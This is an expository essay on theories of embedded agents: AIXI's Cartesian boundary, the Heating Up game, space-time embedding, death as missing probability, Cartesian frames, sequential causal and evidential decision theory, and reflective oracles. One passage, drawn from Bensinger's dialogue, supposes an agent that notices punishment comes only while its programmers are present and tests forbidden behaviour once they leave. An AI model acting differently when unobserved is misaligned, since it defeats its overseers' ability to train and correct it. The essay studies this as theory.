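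Soares called this the Heating Up game, and he argued that no environment of Hutter's kind can represent it, because such an environment takes only the agent's actions as input. If two agents both output X, one on an efficient chip that stays cool and one on a chip that overheats, the cool agent gets 10 and the hot one gets 0. The environment program receives the same symbol from both, so any fixed reward for X is wrong for one of them. P has no fixed reward either, because if an agent works on the hash for an hour, gives up and outputs P, the box has already destroyed itself.

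We could try to fix this by making heat part of the action, so that the agent outputs a pair such as "X, cool" or "X, hot". The environment would then be a function again, and AIXI would choose "X, cool" for a reward of 10. But the agent's hardware may not be able to produce that pair, since the heat comes from the computation that finds X. Whether a clever agent could compute X without overheating depends, as Soares says, on the particular environment and hardware. To score an agent in this game, we have to find it in the world and decide what it "could have done".

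An environment with access to the agent's code can be even more hostile. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring observed in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that for any agent, one such environment gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent 1. So no agent can be asymptotically as good as all the others in every such environment. The hells of a dogmatic prior depend on what the agent does, but here two agents could behave identically and still receive different rewards, because the environment responds to their code.

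### A complete model leaves no action to vary

If the model includes the agent's computer, its heat and the anvil, it becomes a program that takes no input. For an agent that leaves the lever alone, the program might print "leave, 0.6, leave, 0.6" and stop. This output doesn't show what a pull would have given. AIXI predicts the results of other actions by running a program on a different action string, but this program doesn't accept one. Soares asked what it means, for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, to say what "would happen" if the part of the world labelled "agent" output something it does not output. He left the question open and described counterfactual reasoning as not yet well understood.

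Suppose an agent in the Heating Up game thinks briefly, stays cool and outputs P. To work out what X would have given it, we have to alter the model, and we can do so in more than one place.

- We can overwrite the signal on the output wire at the last moment. The computer has done little work, so it is still cool, and the answer is 10.
- We can replace the computation with one that reverses the hash and then outputs X. On this hardware the computer overheats, and the answer is 0.

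The agent takes the action X in both altered worlds, and nothing in the original program favours one alteration over the other. The same difficulty arises in the earlier lever example, where some feature of the room affects both the lever and the agent. A pull is worth 0.5 if we overwrite the signal to the arm, but 0.9 if we change the room until the unaltered agent reaches for the lever by itself.

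AIXI's tape fixes the choice of alteration by definition, because writing an action on the tape amounts to overwriting the output wire. In the Heating Up game, this alteration makes X look free. An agent with more computing power would face the same choice, so the difficulty does not come from how hard the world is to compute.

### Why AIXI is not on its own list

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how uncomputable AIXI is. The hierarchy ranks problems by how far they are beyond what a program can solve by printing the right answer and stopping.

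| | Level | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|---|
| A computable function | Δ⁰₁ | Print the answer and stop |
| The environments on AIXI's list | Σ⁰₁ | Approach each probability from below, with no known error at any stage |
| AIXI with a small tolerance ε | Δ⁰₂ (limit computable) | Give a provisional answer that eventually stops changing, with no sign that it has |
| Exact AIXI | Beyond Δ⁰₂ | Not even that |

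The Δ⁰₂ level also contains exactly what a computer could calculate with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will stop. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be no higher than this level, because it is the highest that an ordinary computer can approximate.

Ties help explain why exactness makes such a difference. If pulling and leaving have exactly the same value, successive approximations may keep switching forever between putting one slightly ahead and putting the other ahead. With a tolerance of ε, we can keep the current answer unless the other action looks better by more than ε/2. Once the approximations are steady enough, the answer stops changing, and the chosen action is within ε of the best. For any ε, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable version of AIXI that is within ε of optimal, even for an agent with no final step.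 They also prove that finding such a policy is undecidable, meaning that no program can do it and then stop.

Therefore, no environment on AIXI's list can contain a working AIXI. Suppose one did, and the agent could type any history into this second machine and read on a screen what AIXI would do next. The environment would have to give the correct action a probability above 1/2 to predict the screen. We could then approximate the probabilities of all the actions from below, in parallel, and stop as soon as one passed 1/2. This would compute AIXI's policy, which is impossible. The same argument rules out the version with a tolerance.

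The argument concerns AIXI's whole rule, for every history. A single AIXI under the doctrine "never pull" may behave so predictably that a short program on the list could predict it. But without a grain of truth, nothing guarantees that a program on the list can predict AIXI in general.

An agent with limited computation has the same problem. Soares considers a predictor that includes only programs of length up to l that run for at most t steps per turn. The predictor itself needs more than t steps per turn to run them all, so any world that computes it also needs more than t steps. The predictor therefore assigns probability 0 to its own existence. AIXItl needs about t·2ˡ steps per turn, so with l = 1,000 it exceeds its own time limit by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) points out that two identical AIXItl machines in one room could never fully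 model each other.

Any agent that the world computes has to reason about something larger than itself, and *Embedded Agency* lists this as a basic obstacle to a theory of such agents. Soares thought that a solution would need a theory of logical uncertainty, which would assign probabilities to the results of computations too long to run. In 2015 he judged that no satisfactory theory of this kind existed. Reflective oracles later offered another way to resolve the mismatch in computability, by letting a list of environments include agents that reason about that same list.

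### One choice, made before the agent starts

Orseau and Ring instead removed the input channel from the definition of an agent. In 2011 they had already let the environment read and modify the agent's source code, and their 2012 paper went further in two stages.

In the first stage, space embedding, the agent's code and memory are inside the environment, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At each step the current policy proposes its successor, and the environment returns the one the agent will actually have. A falling anvil can now damage the agent by making the returned successor differ from the proposed one. The agent no longer needs separate percepts, because the environment can write whatever the agent learns directly into its memory.

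In the second stage, space-time embedding, the environment also runs the agent's code. The world then determines how much computation the agent gets, so the definition needs no separate time limit. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The environment uses that tape, which was private in Hutter's picture, like any other working tape.

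The best agent is then

π* = argmax V(π₁), over all initial programs π₁ of at most l bits

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

with the sum over all possible πₜ. Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t. The distribution ρ is a model of the universe, and it gives the probability of each next content. The utility function u scores a history between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ sum to 1 over all steps. So the formula takes an average over what the agent's bits may turn into, adds the utility of the result, and repeats from there. The bound l is the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. Without it, the best initial program might be infinitely long. After the first step the agent may outgrow the bound, if the world lets it.

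AIXI's formula has a maximum before every sum over percepts, but this one has a single maximum, at the front, which ranges over strings of bits. ρ predicts everything the agent does afterwards.

In the two-step lever example, suppose the programmers can install a program that always leaves the lever alone and earns 1.2 in total, or one that pulls it once, then adapts, and earns 1.3. If the adaptive program overheats its chip in one run out of ten and earns nothing in those runs, its average total is 0.9 · 1.3 = 1.17, so the programmers should install the simpler program. AIXI's formula can't make this comparison because it leaves out the physical effects of computing its maxima.

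Orseau and Ring also give an example from a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules, such as Conway's Game of Life. The designer fills in a square of l cells. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the agent, its "heart", survives, and 0 after that. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial square contains machinery that detects and avoids them. Once the grid starts running, nothing marks the edge of the agent. Its heart may drift out of the original square, and πₜ becomes just a window onto some part of the world.

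This removes the need to say what a running agent would have received for an action it did not take. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as the programmers, make genuine choices. Self-reference causes no trouble for the definition either. An embedded agent affects the world just by calculating the effects of its actions, but the formula scores every initial program under these conditions and picks the one with the highest score, which deals with self-reference to whatever extent raises its score.

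But the programmers still have to compare the bits they will write with bits they won't. They are part of the environment too, as Orseau and Ring acknowledge, so a complete ρ would already predict what they write. The designers now face the counterfactual question that the agent faced before. Soares objected that the formula requires a ρ that already describes our beliefs about the world, so it explains little about how an agent inside the world could come to have such beliefs. Orseau and Ring admit to a great lack of insight into ρ. Their formula also doesn't specify how the running agent should make decisions. The best program might contain a table of actions and expected rewards much like AIXI's, or nothing of the kind.

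### What an agent with a channel can learn anyway

Hutter has maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He argues that people believed for centuries in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. They avoided cliffs because they knew what falls did, and AIXI can learn such regularities from its percepts.

In Bensinger's dialogue, a character named Xia makes this defence. She suggests a scanner that passes over AIXItl's transistors and reports their states as observations. The engineers could hold a magnet to a fuse and let the agent discover that its right arm slows down. They could also lower the reward a little as the agent starts to lift the anvil. She argues that universal mixtures generalise extremely well, so after eight dangers the agent should be able to predict the ninth. In the numerical example, this training is meant to raise q above 1/6. The agent needs to expect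 zeros after the anvil, but it doesn't need to know why they would come.

Bensinger's own character replies that some dangers give no warning, so there is no series of near misses to learn from. The agent also learns what its programmers consider dangerous, and it will notice that punishments come only when their hands are near the button. Once they have left the room, it has a reason to find out whether approaching the cliff edge is still punished. It might suspect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and the small punishments near the edge are no evidence against that. The calculation that would send it over the edge also makes AIXI pull the lever when two steps are left.

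His other reply is that someone who sees other people die, or take drugs, can draw conclusions about a class of minds that includes their own. None of AIXI's hypotheses place it in such a class, so it has to reach the same prediction by finding a pattern in its percepts.

I don't think either side can claim a theorem here.

 

AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to converge only for the actions it takes, so until it drops an anvil, q depends on its prior and on how well it generalises. The formula does not establish Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI will drop the anvil, or the assurance that it won't.

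AIXI faces a firmer limit on what it can learn about itself. If damage to the robot makes its left arm move whenever the agent chooses the right one, AIXI can learn this, because it is just another computable environment, in which "right" has the effect of "left". But AIXI cannot learn that the choice itself is damaged, because its formula assumes that the choice is always correct. A variant of AIXI that recalculates its past actions can partly get around this.

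In the discussion below *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagined an AIXI with a camera and a mirror. It could learn enough physics to simulate its own sensors, circuits and motors, so the participant asked why it would not learn to protect them. The same participant then found the obstacle, which is that even a faithful simulation has to take the voltage on the output wire from the action tape, so nothing that happens inside the simulated computer affects that wire. Another participant argued that AIXItl might notice that its memory chips follow its calculations and still not pay a penny to shield them from cosmic rays.

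An environment program could also ignore the tape and simulate the agent's computer, including its output. It would keep its weight as long as it predicted the agent's behaviour correctly. But a program that ignores the tape predicts the same rewards for every action, so it adds the same amount to each action's value and doesn't affect which one is best. Even if such programs held nearly all the weight, giving AIXI an almost perfect description of itself, AIXI would choose its actions based only on the programs that do read the tape.

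### Missing probability as death

Xia's last suggestions concern death. She proposes deleting every hypothesis in which rewards continue after signs of imminent death, but nobody can list all those signs in advance. She also proposes starting the agent in a simulated hell so that it will expect to return there if its body is destroyed, but Bensinger's character objects that such a large false belief would distort the agent's other beliefs. She then proposes adding programs that can print a special symbol for death.

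Universal mixtures already contain something similar, since one can read the probability missing from a semimeasure as the chance that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a 2016 result by Martin and colleagues, who showed that this missing probability is equivalent to a chance of moving to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If so, AIXI's definition has always included a concept of death, with a value of 0.

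Wyeth and Hutter give an example in that paper. At each step the agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent prefers to stay alive.

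Subtracting 3 from both rewards would not change the agent's choices if it could not die, because every policy would lose the same amount. Since the agent can die, the subtraction reverses its preference. Action 1 forever is now worth −2 and action 2 forever is worth −1/3, because dying early ends the negative rewards. Whether such an agent avoids death therefore depends on where its designers happened to set the zero of the reward scale. Martin and colleagues studied this suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

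An agent also learns little about its own death from experience. A candidate that predicts a probability of 1/2 of dying at every step loses half its weight, relative to one that predicts no death, each time the agent survives, so after ten steps it has 1/1024 of its original relative weight. A candidate that predicts death only if the anvil falls loses no weight while the anvil stays where it is. AIXI's belief about whether an untried action would kill it is therefore again its prior.

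In their December 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter question the whole interpretation. They consider it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance, meaning that any way of distributing it over possible continuations is allowed. They evaluate policies with a Choquet integral, a way to take averages when probabilities are incomplete, which here amounts to assuming the worst continuation.

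Suppose a candidate gives a reward of 1 probability 0.5, a reward of 0 probability 0.3, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. If the missing 0.2 means death, it contributes 0 and the value is 0.5. If it means ignorance, the value could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and the worst case is again 0.5. The two readings agree whenever rewards are non-negative, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then gives the standard value function. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, the value is −0.3 if the gap means death and −0.5 in the worst case if it means ignorance. An agent that reads the gap as ignorance therefore has no incentive to seek it out. But on this reading the gap is unrelated to anvils, and the mixture does not represent the agent's destruction.

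### The boundary as a modelling choice

All of these proposals either keep a fixed boundary between agent and world or, like Orseau and Ring's, drop it after the first step. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proposed Cartesian frames, in which we choose the boundary when we describe a world. Given a set W of possible worlds, a frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair of one option from A and one from E. We can write it as a matrix with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

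For the lever, the rows are "pull" and "leave", and the columns are "live" and "dead". Garrabrant says an agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside that set. The lever agent can ensure that nobody touches the lever, but it can't ensure a reward of 1.

Frames have no percept channel, so what an agent can observe follows from its list of options. An agent can observe whether the lever is live if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches one of them when the lever is live and the other when it is dead. The two-row frame has no option "pull if live, leave if dead", so the agent can't observe the lever's state. If we install a lamp that lights up when the lever is live, we have to add that row and its opposite, and the state becomes observable.

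The same worlds usually allow many frames. In the Heating Up game, we can take the output symbols as the agent's options and put the computer in the environment, with a column for a cool machine and a column for a hot one. X then gives 10 in the cool column and 0 in the hot one, and the agent does not control the column. We can instead take as options the programs that someone might install, with the hardware as the only column. The program that reverses the hash then gives 0. These frames correspond to the two ways of altering the model, at the output wire and at the computation.

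W does not determine which frame to use. The definition of a frame also requires a world for every cell, including those in rows the agent will never choose, but it does not specify where those worlds come from.

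## Conditioning on an action versus intervening on it (2015)

We can compute the probability of a percept given an action from a joint model either by conditioning on the action or by intervening on it. Philosophers have long debated these two rules for single choices, under the names evidential and causal decision theory. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) extended both theories to agents that act repeatedly. They found two versions of the evidential theory but only one of the causal theory.

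### A hidden state behind the action

Their model adds a hidden state s, which stands for facts that the agent can't observe but that may affect both its action and its percept. For a single choice, the joint probability has three factors:

μ(s, a, e) = μ(s) · μ(a | s) · μ(e | s, a)

The middle factor describes the agent. It gives the probability that the agent takes action a in a world with hidden state s. The two rules are

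conditioning: μ(e | a) = Σ μ(s | a) · μ(e | s, a)

intervening: μ(e | do(a)) = Σ μ(s) · μ(e | s, a)

with the sums over all hidden states. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do(a) notation as part of his calculus of interventions. Intervening deletes the factor μ(a | s). The two formulas therefore differ only in the weight they give each hidden state.

The earlier example, in which the room affects both the lever and the agent, fits this model. The hidden state is either universe A, where the lever is live and the agent pulls it with probability 0.9, or universe B, where it is dead and the agent pulls it with probability 0.1. Each has a prior probability of 1/2. An agent that conditions expects 0.9 from pulling, so it pulls. An agent that intervenes expects 0.5 from pulling, as AIXI does, so it leaves the lever alone.

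The figure of 0.9 is correct if the agent pulls nine times in ten in universe A and one time in ten in universe B. But an agent that conditions will pull in both universes. With a hundred such levers, half of them live, it would pull them all and get about 50, although it expected 90. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this kind of mismatch. Their model gives every action a positive probability, while the agent's actual policy is deterministic, and they assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter for planning. Whether an agent should count its own choice as evidence at all is still in dispute.

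### Newcomb's problem and the kitten

Everitt and colleagues use two standard problems to show that neither rule always does better. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and left it empty otherwise.

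In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Half of all agents have it. Infected agents pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite costs 10. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected values are:

| Choice | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 990,000 | 500,000 |
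| Take both boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Don't pet it | −2 | −5 |

An agent that intervenes takes both boxes because they contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever the predictor did. It also pets the kitten, since petting doesn't cause the infection. An agent that conditions takes only the opaque box and doesn't pet the kitten, because taking one box is evidence that it is full and petting is evidence of an infection. The two agents choose different boxes whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues think that similar situations are common, such as when an employer predicts whether an employee is trustworthy, and that predictors with access to an AI's source code could be much more accurate.

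They judge a rule by how much utility it gets. By that standard, causal reasoning fails in Newcomb's problem and evidential reasoning fails in the toxoplasmosis problem, so they accept neither as the final answer. Not all philosophers share their view of Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

Both problems have the same three factors, with a hidden state that affects the action and the percept. In the first, the hidden state is a prediction about how the agent decides, and in the second it is a parasite. If we think the correlation should count in the first case but not in the second, we are relying on something the probabilities don't include.

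### Three rules for many steps

With several steps, the model becomes

μ(s, a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = μ(s) · μ(a₁ | s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) · μ(a₂ | s, a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂) · …

The hidden state never changes, but it can affect every action and every percept. The agent wants the largest total reward up to a fixed last step m. Under each of the three rules, the value of taking action a after history h and then following the policy π is

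V(ha) = Σ p(e) · (r + V(hae))

with the sum over the possible next percepts e, where r is the reward in e. Only the probability p(e) differs:

- Action-evidential: p(e) = μ(e | h, a) = Σ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a). The agent treats its next action as evidence about the hidden state. When it evaluates later steps, it adds each later action to the evidence only as it gets there.
- Policy-evidential: p(e) = μ(e | h, a, π) = Σ μ(s | h, a, π) · μ(e | s, h, a, π). The agent treats its whole plan as evidence. It conditions on the event that all its actions up to step m are the ones π prescribes.
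- Causal: p(e) = μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a). The agent's belief about the hidden state depends on the history so far, and the action under consideration doesn't change it.

Everitt and colleagues summarise the difference between the evidential rules as "what I do next" versus "the kind of agent I am". They also require plans to be time consistent, meaning that the planned action must still have the highest value after every possible history.

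### Why only evidential reasoning splits

Suppose the lever agent has two steps left, and at each step it pulls with probability 0.9 in universe A and 0.1 in universe B. It considers pulling twice, whatever happens. If it conditions on the first pull only, it expects a first reward of 0.9. If it conditions on both pulls, the weights of the universes are proportional to 0.9² and 0.1², so it expects 0.81/0.82 ≈ 0.99. The second pull can't cause the first reward, but it is evidence about the lever, which the first reward also depends on.

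If the agent intervenes on both pulls, this evidence disappears, because the intervention deletes the factors 0.9 and 0.1 at both steps. The probability of the first two percepts is then

Σ μ(s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) · μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂)

To get the probability of e₁ alone, we sum over all values of e₂. The last factor then sums to 1 whatever a₂ is, which leaves Σ μ(s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁), so the agent expects 0.5. The later factors sum to 1 in the same way for a plan of any length. Intervening on a whole policy therefore gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next action, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that there is only one sequential causal rule.

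Pulling the lever twice regardless of the first reward is not a time-consistent plan, because after a reward of 0 the agent would rather leave the lever and get 0.6. Pulling again only after a reward of 1 is time consistent. The model gives this plan probability 0.9 · 0.9 in universe A and 0.1 · 0.9 in universe B, so the policy-evidential agent expects 0.9 from the first pull, as the action-evidential agent does.

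The two evidential rules do disagree in a version of the toxoplasmosis problem with a doctor. At the first step, the agent can give up 4 units of utility for a treatment that removes all risk. Without the treatment, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill immediately and loses 10 units. Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten.

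The action-evidential agent assigns a probability of 2/5 to falling ill immediately. It expects a utility of about −4.3 without the doctor, so it goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent also treats its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, which lowers its probability of falling ill immediately to 10/31. It expects about −3.5 without the doctor, so it doesn't go. The causal agent expects −4.4 without the doctor and goes, although it would pet a kitten if it met one.

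In the example, an agent that has already fallen ill still takes a second action, which has no effect on its reward, and each of its two options has probability 1/2. These probabilities should not matter, but the policy-evidential figure depends on them. If they are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, a plan that skips the doctor and includes the likely option is worth about −4.9, which is worse than going. The same plan with the unlikely option is worth about −1.3, because an agent that follows it is very unlikely to have fallen ill. Everitt and colleagues considered whether a policy-evidential agent could make bad percepts look improbable by planning improbable actions after them. They answered that most such plans would not be time consistent, since the agent would later no longer want to carry them out. But here both plans are time consistent, because the agent has no reason to prefer either option.

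In one sequential version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can look into the opaque box for free before choosing. The causal agent is indifferent to looking, because it will take both boxes anyway and expects $501,000. Both evidential agents refuse to look, because they expect $990,000 from taking only the opaque box without looking. If they looked, they would take both boxes, since taking both is worth $1,000 more once they know what is in the opaque box. The action-evidential agent values the plan to look and then take both at $501,000. The policy-evidential agent values it at only $11,000, because it counts the plan to take both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty.

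In the other version, the agent can pay $300,000, before the prediction, for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent expects $501,000 without the contract and $700,000 with it, so it signs. The fine makes the agent take one box, and signing causes the predictor to expect this. The evidential agents expect $990,000 without the contract, so they don't sign.

### What the rules need besides joint probabilities

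Both evidential rules use only the probabilities of histories. The action-evidential rule is the ratio λ(hae)/λ(ha), and the 2015 model gives every action a positive probability so that this ratio is always defined. The policy-evidential rule also needs a final time step, because a policy that goes on forever typically has probability 0.

The causal rule needs more information. We can see this by comparing universes A and B with a model that has no hidden state. In that model, the agent pulls half the time, and each pull pays 1 with probability 0.9 by pure chance.

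| | Universes A and B | No hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Pull, reward 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pull, reward 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leave, reward 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected from a pull, conditioning | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected from a pull, intervening | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The two models give every history the same probability, so watching the agent could not distinguish them, yet the causal agent leaves the lever in one and pulls it in the other. Everitt and colleagues show that we can merge the hidden states of any model in this way. Merging never affects the evidential rules, but it changes the causal rule wherever that rule differed from the action-evidential one. The modeller has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding.

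This problem affects causal models in general. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) points out that the extra information needed to predict those effects is easy to overlook, because Pearl's causal diagrams look just like diagrams of ordinary statistical dependence.

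An agent could try to get this information by experiment, but because it is inside the world, it cannot assign its own actions from outside, as the causal rule requires. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the data that each rule requires. The evidential rule needs only observations of what similar agents do and get when facing the same choice. The causal rule needs an outsider to the system to assign actions to such agents at random, so that a predictor could not have foreseen the assignment. In the lever room, agents observed pulling would average 0.9, while agents randomly assigned to pull would average 0.5.

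*Subjective Causality* (2024) starts from preferences instead. It proves that if a decision maker's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, we can construct a causal model, probabilities and utilities that reproduce those preferences. The theorem takes these preferences as given, so it doesn't help an agent that is still trying to work out what an intervention would do.

### The marked action variable

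To delete the factor μ(a | s), we have to know which variable is the action, so causal decision theory needs a model in which that variable is marked. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) draws it as a "decision node" with a double border and cuts the links from its causes. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the corresponding variable for causal agents represents a physical fact about how the agent's body behaves.

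Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that an accurate description of the world would contain no such variable. It would contain transistors whose behavior produces the action. We could draw a boundary around some of them and call those "the agent's action", but this becomes difficult if, for example, the agent runs on several machines. They also doubt that the causal rule can account for side effects of the computation, such as overheating, if the model leaves out individual transistors.

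In the Heating Up game, whether intervening gives the right answer depends on which event we mark as the action. P pays 1 and X pays 10, but both pay 0 if the computer overheats. Suppose the hidden state is the temperature, and the computer is hot with probability 0.2. A hot computer outputs X with probability 0.9 and a cool one with probability 0.001. If we mark the output as the action, an agent that intervenes expects 0.8 · 10 = 8 from X and 0.8 from P. It chooses X, but the computation needed to find X overheats the computer, so it gets 0. An agent that conditions expects about 0.04 from X and 0.98 from P, so it chooses P and gets 1. If we instead mark the choice of program as the action, intervening also gives the right answer, because the heat is then an effect of the action.

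The marked variable does the same job as AIXI's action tape. When the agent predicts what it will do, the model treats the action as part of the world, with causes like any other part. When the agent evaluates an action, the model treats it as an input from outside. This restores part of the Cartesian boundary, and the modeller has to choose where to put it.

Functional decision theory intervenes on a different variable, the output of the agent's decision function wherever that function runs, including inside a predictor. This intervention would change a logical fact, and MacDermott and colleagues note that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could learn what would follow from changing it.

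### When the rules agree with AIXI

AIXI corresponds to intervening on every action, past ones included. *Directed Information* (2026) states that, in general, intervening on a whole sequence of inputs gives the outputs a probability of the form ν(e||a), as in AIXI's environments. With a hidden state, the result is Σ μ(s) · μ(e||a, s), a mixture in which each hidden state acts as an environment with weight μ(s). The probabilities of the actions don't appear in it. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) makes the related point that the reward AIXI expects from a decision doesn't depend on how uncertain it is about making that decision.

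The causal rule of 2015 differs from AIXI because it intervenes only on the action under consideration. All three rules treat past actions, which are part of the history h, as evidence. If the causal agent looks one step ahead and leaves the lever alone in universe A or B, the weight of A falls from 1/2 to 0.1, and after a second step of leaving it, to 1/82. AIXI's belief stays at 1/2. The causal agent left the lever only because 0.5 is less than 0.6, and it would have done so in either universe, so its choice is no evidence against A. Meulemans and colleagues describe a causal rule that avoids this error by letting only percepts change the weights.

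If the agent's behaviour tells it nothing about the rest of the world, the difference between conditioning and intervening on the next action disappears. Wyeth and Hutter show this for a universal mixture of pairs, each made up of a policy π and an environment ν. If the weight of each pair is the product w(π) · w(ν), the joint probability of a history is

(Σ w(π) · π(a||e)) · (Σ w(ν) · ν(e||a))

and the first bracket cancels when we condition on the actions. What remains is AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor. For the lever, this means replacing universes A and B with four equally likely ones, which combine a live or dead lever with an agent that pulls with probability 0.9 or 0.1. A pull is still evidence about what kind of agent this is, but the lever is live in half of the universes for each kind. The agent expects 0.5 from a pull whether it conditions or intervenes, and past actions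 don't change its belief about the lever either.

The action-evidential and causal rules also agree once the hidden state is certain. After a pull that yields 1, only universe A remains possible, and both rules assign a value of 1 to another pull, as AIXI does.

The policy-evidential rule can still differ in both cases. Suppose there is no hidden state, and each pull pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. With two steps left, the agent plans to pull now and leave the lever next time, since leaving is worth 0.6 and pulling is worth 0.5. Its model assigns probability 0.9 to pulling again after a reward of 1, and 0.1 after a reward of 0. Conditioning on the plan to leave next time therefore lowers the probability of a first reward of 1, and the policy-evidential agent expects only 0.1 from the first pull. The other two rules and AIXI give 0.5. The policy-evidential rule agrees with them if only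 one step is left, or if the model gives the rest of the plan the same probability whatever percept comes next.

An embedded agent can't assume that its policy and environment are independent. If the agent's temperature affects its rewards, or if another machine runs the same program, its action is evidence about something it hasn't observed, and the weights no longer factor into one term for the policy and one for the environment.

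## Reflective oracles and agents inside their own hypothesis class (2015–2016)

An agent that shares its world with a copy of itself can learn to predict the copy only if its hypotheses include worlds that contain such agents. AIXI's hypotheses don't, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described a hypothetical device, the reflective oracle, that lets an agent's hypotheses include worlds containing the agent itself.

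### The grain-of-truth problem

Suppose an agent has a list of models and follows a policy that is optimal under a mixture over them. If the world contains a second agent that follows the same policy, the list needs a model of that agent. Adding one changes the mixture, and the new mixture may have a different optimal policy. That policy would then be missing from the list, and adding it would change the mixture again. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large list that contains the optimal policies for its own mixtures.

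The problem comes from a 1993 paper by Kalai and Lehrer, and for two decades only toy solutions existed. One is for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner 0. The list contains only policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other agent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these is to cooperate until the other agent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is also a policy on the list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this solution fails if we add "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. The best response may then be to try cooperating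 again after both have defected, and no policy on the list does that.

The same loop can occur within a single step. Suppose a second agent, the setter, secretly makes the lever live or dead just before the first agent acts. The setter gets 1 if the first agent pulls a dead lever or leaves a live one, and 0 otherwise. If both agents are ordinary programs that know each other's code, each could try to predict the other by running it, but then neither would ever finish. Also, no definite prediction could be right. If the setter predicted a pull, it would make the lever dead, but an agent that predicted this would leave the lever alone, so the setter would make it live. Giving the agents a halting oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions only about programs that have no such oracle.

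### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, escape the loop by allowing some random answers. They consider machines that can flip coins and put questions to an oracle. Each question names a machine T, an input and a threshold p, and asks whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p when T has access to this same oracle. An oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules for every question:

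- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is 0.

If neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random with any probability. For a machine that always outputs 0 or 1, neither rule applies only when its probability of outputting 1 is exactly p.

Suppose a machine T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7, but it is free in between. A stricter version of the definition requires the answers to switch at a single cutoff, for example 0.6. Another machine can then find the cutoff by asking about one threshold after another, and treat T as a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The oracle thus turns a semimeasure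 into a probability measure, with no missing probability to interpret as death or ignorance.

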